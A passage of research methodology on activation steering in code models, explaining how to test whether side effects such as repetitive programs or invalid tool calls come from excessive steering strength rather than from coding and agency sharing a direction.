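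When side effects come from an intervention that is too strong, they appear mainly at high strengths, often whether the researcher adds or subtracts the vector, and random vectors produce them too. When Rahman and colleagues increased the strength of a library direction from 1 to 4.5, CodeGemma used the target library more often, but its programs eventually became repetitive or incomplete. A model in that state might also make fewer valid tool calls, whatever the vector represents.

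The test should therefore cover a range of strengths around the vector's natural length and check that the output is still usable at each one. Ong and colleagues kept only strengths at which the text did not become repetitive and its perplexity under the unsteered model rose by at most 20%. For coding, the researcher should also check that programs run and that tool calls have valid arguments. If the intended effect appears at a strength where the output passes these checks, and the side effects appear only at higher strengths, the side effects probably come from steering too strongly, not from coding and agency sharing a direction.
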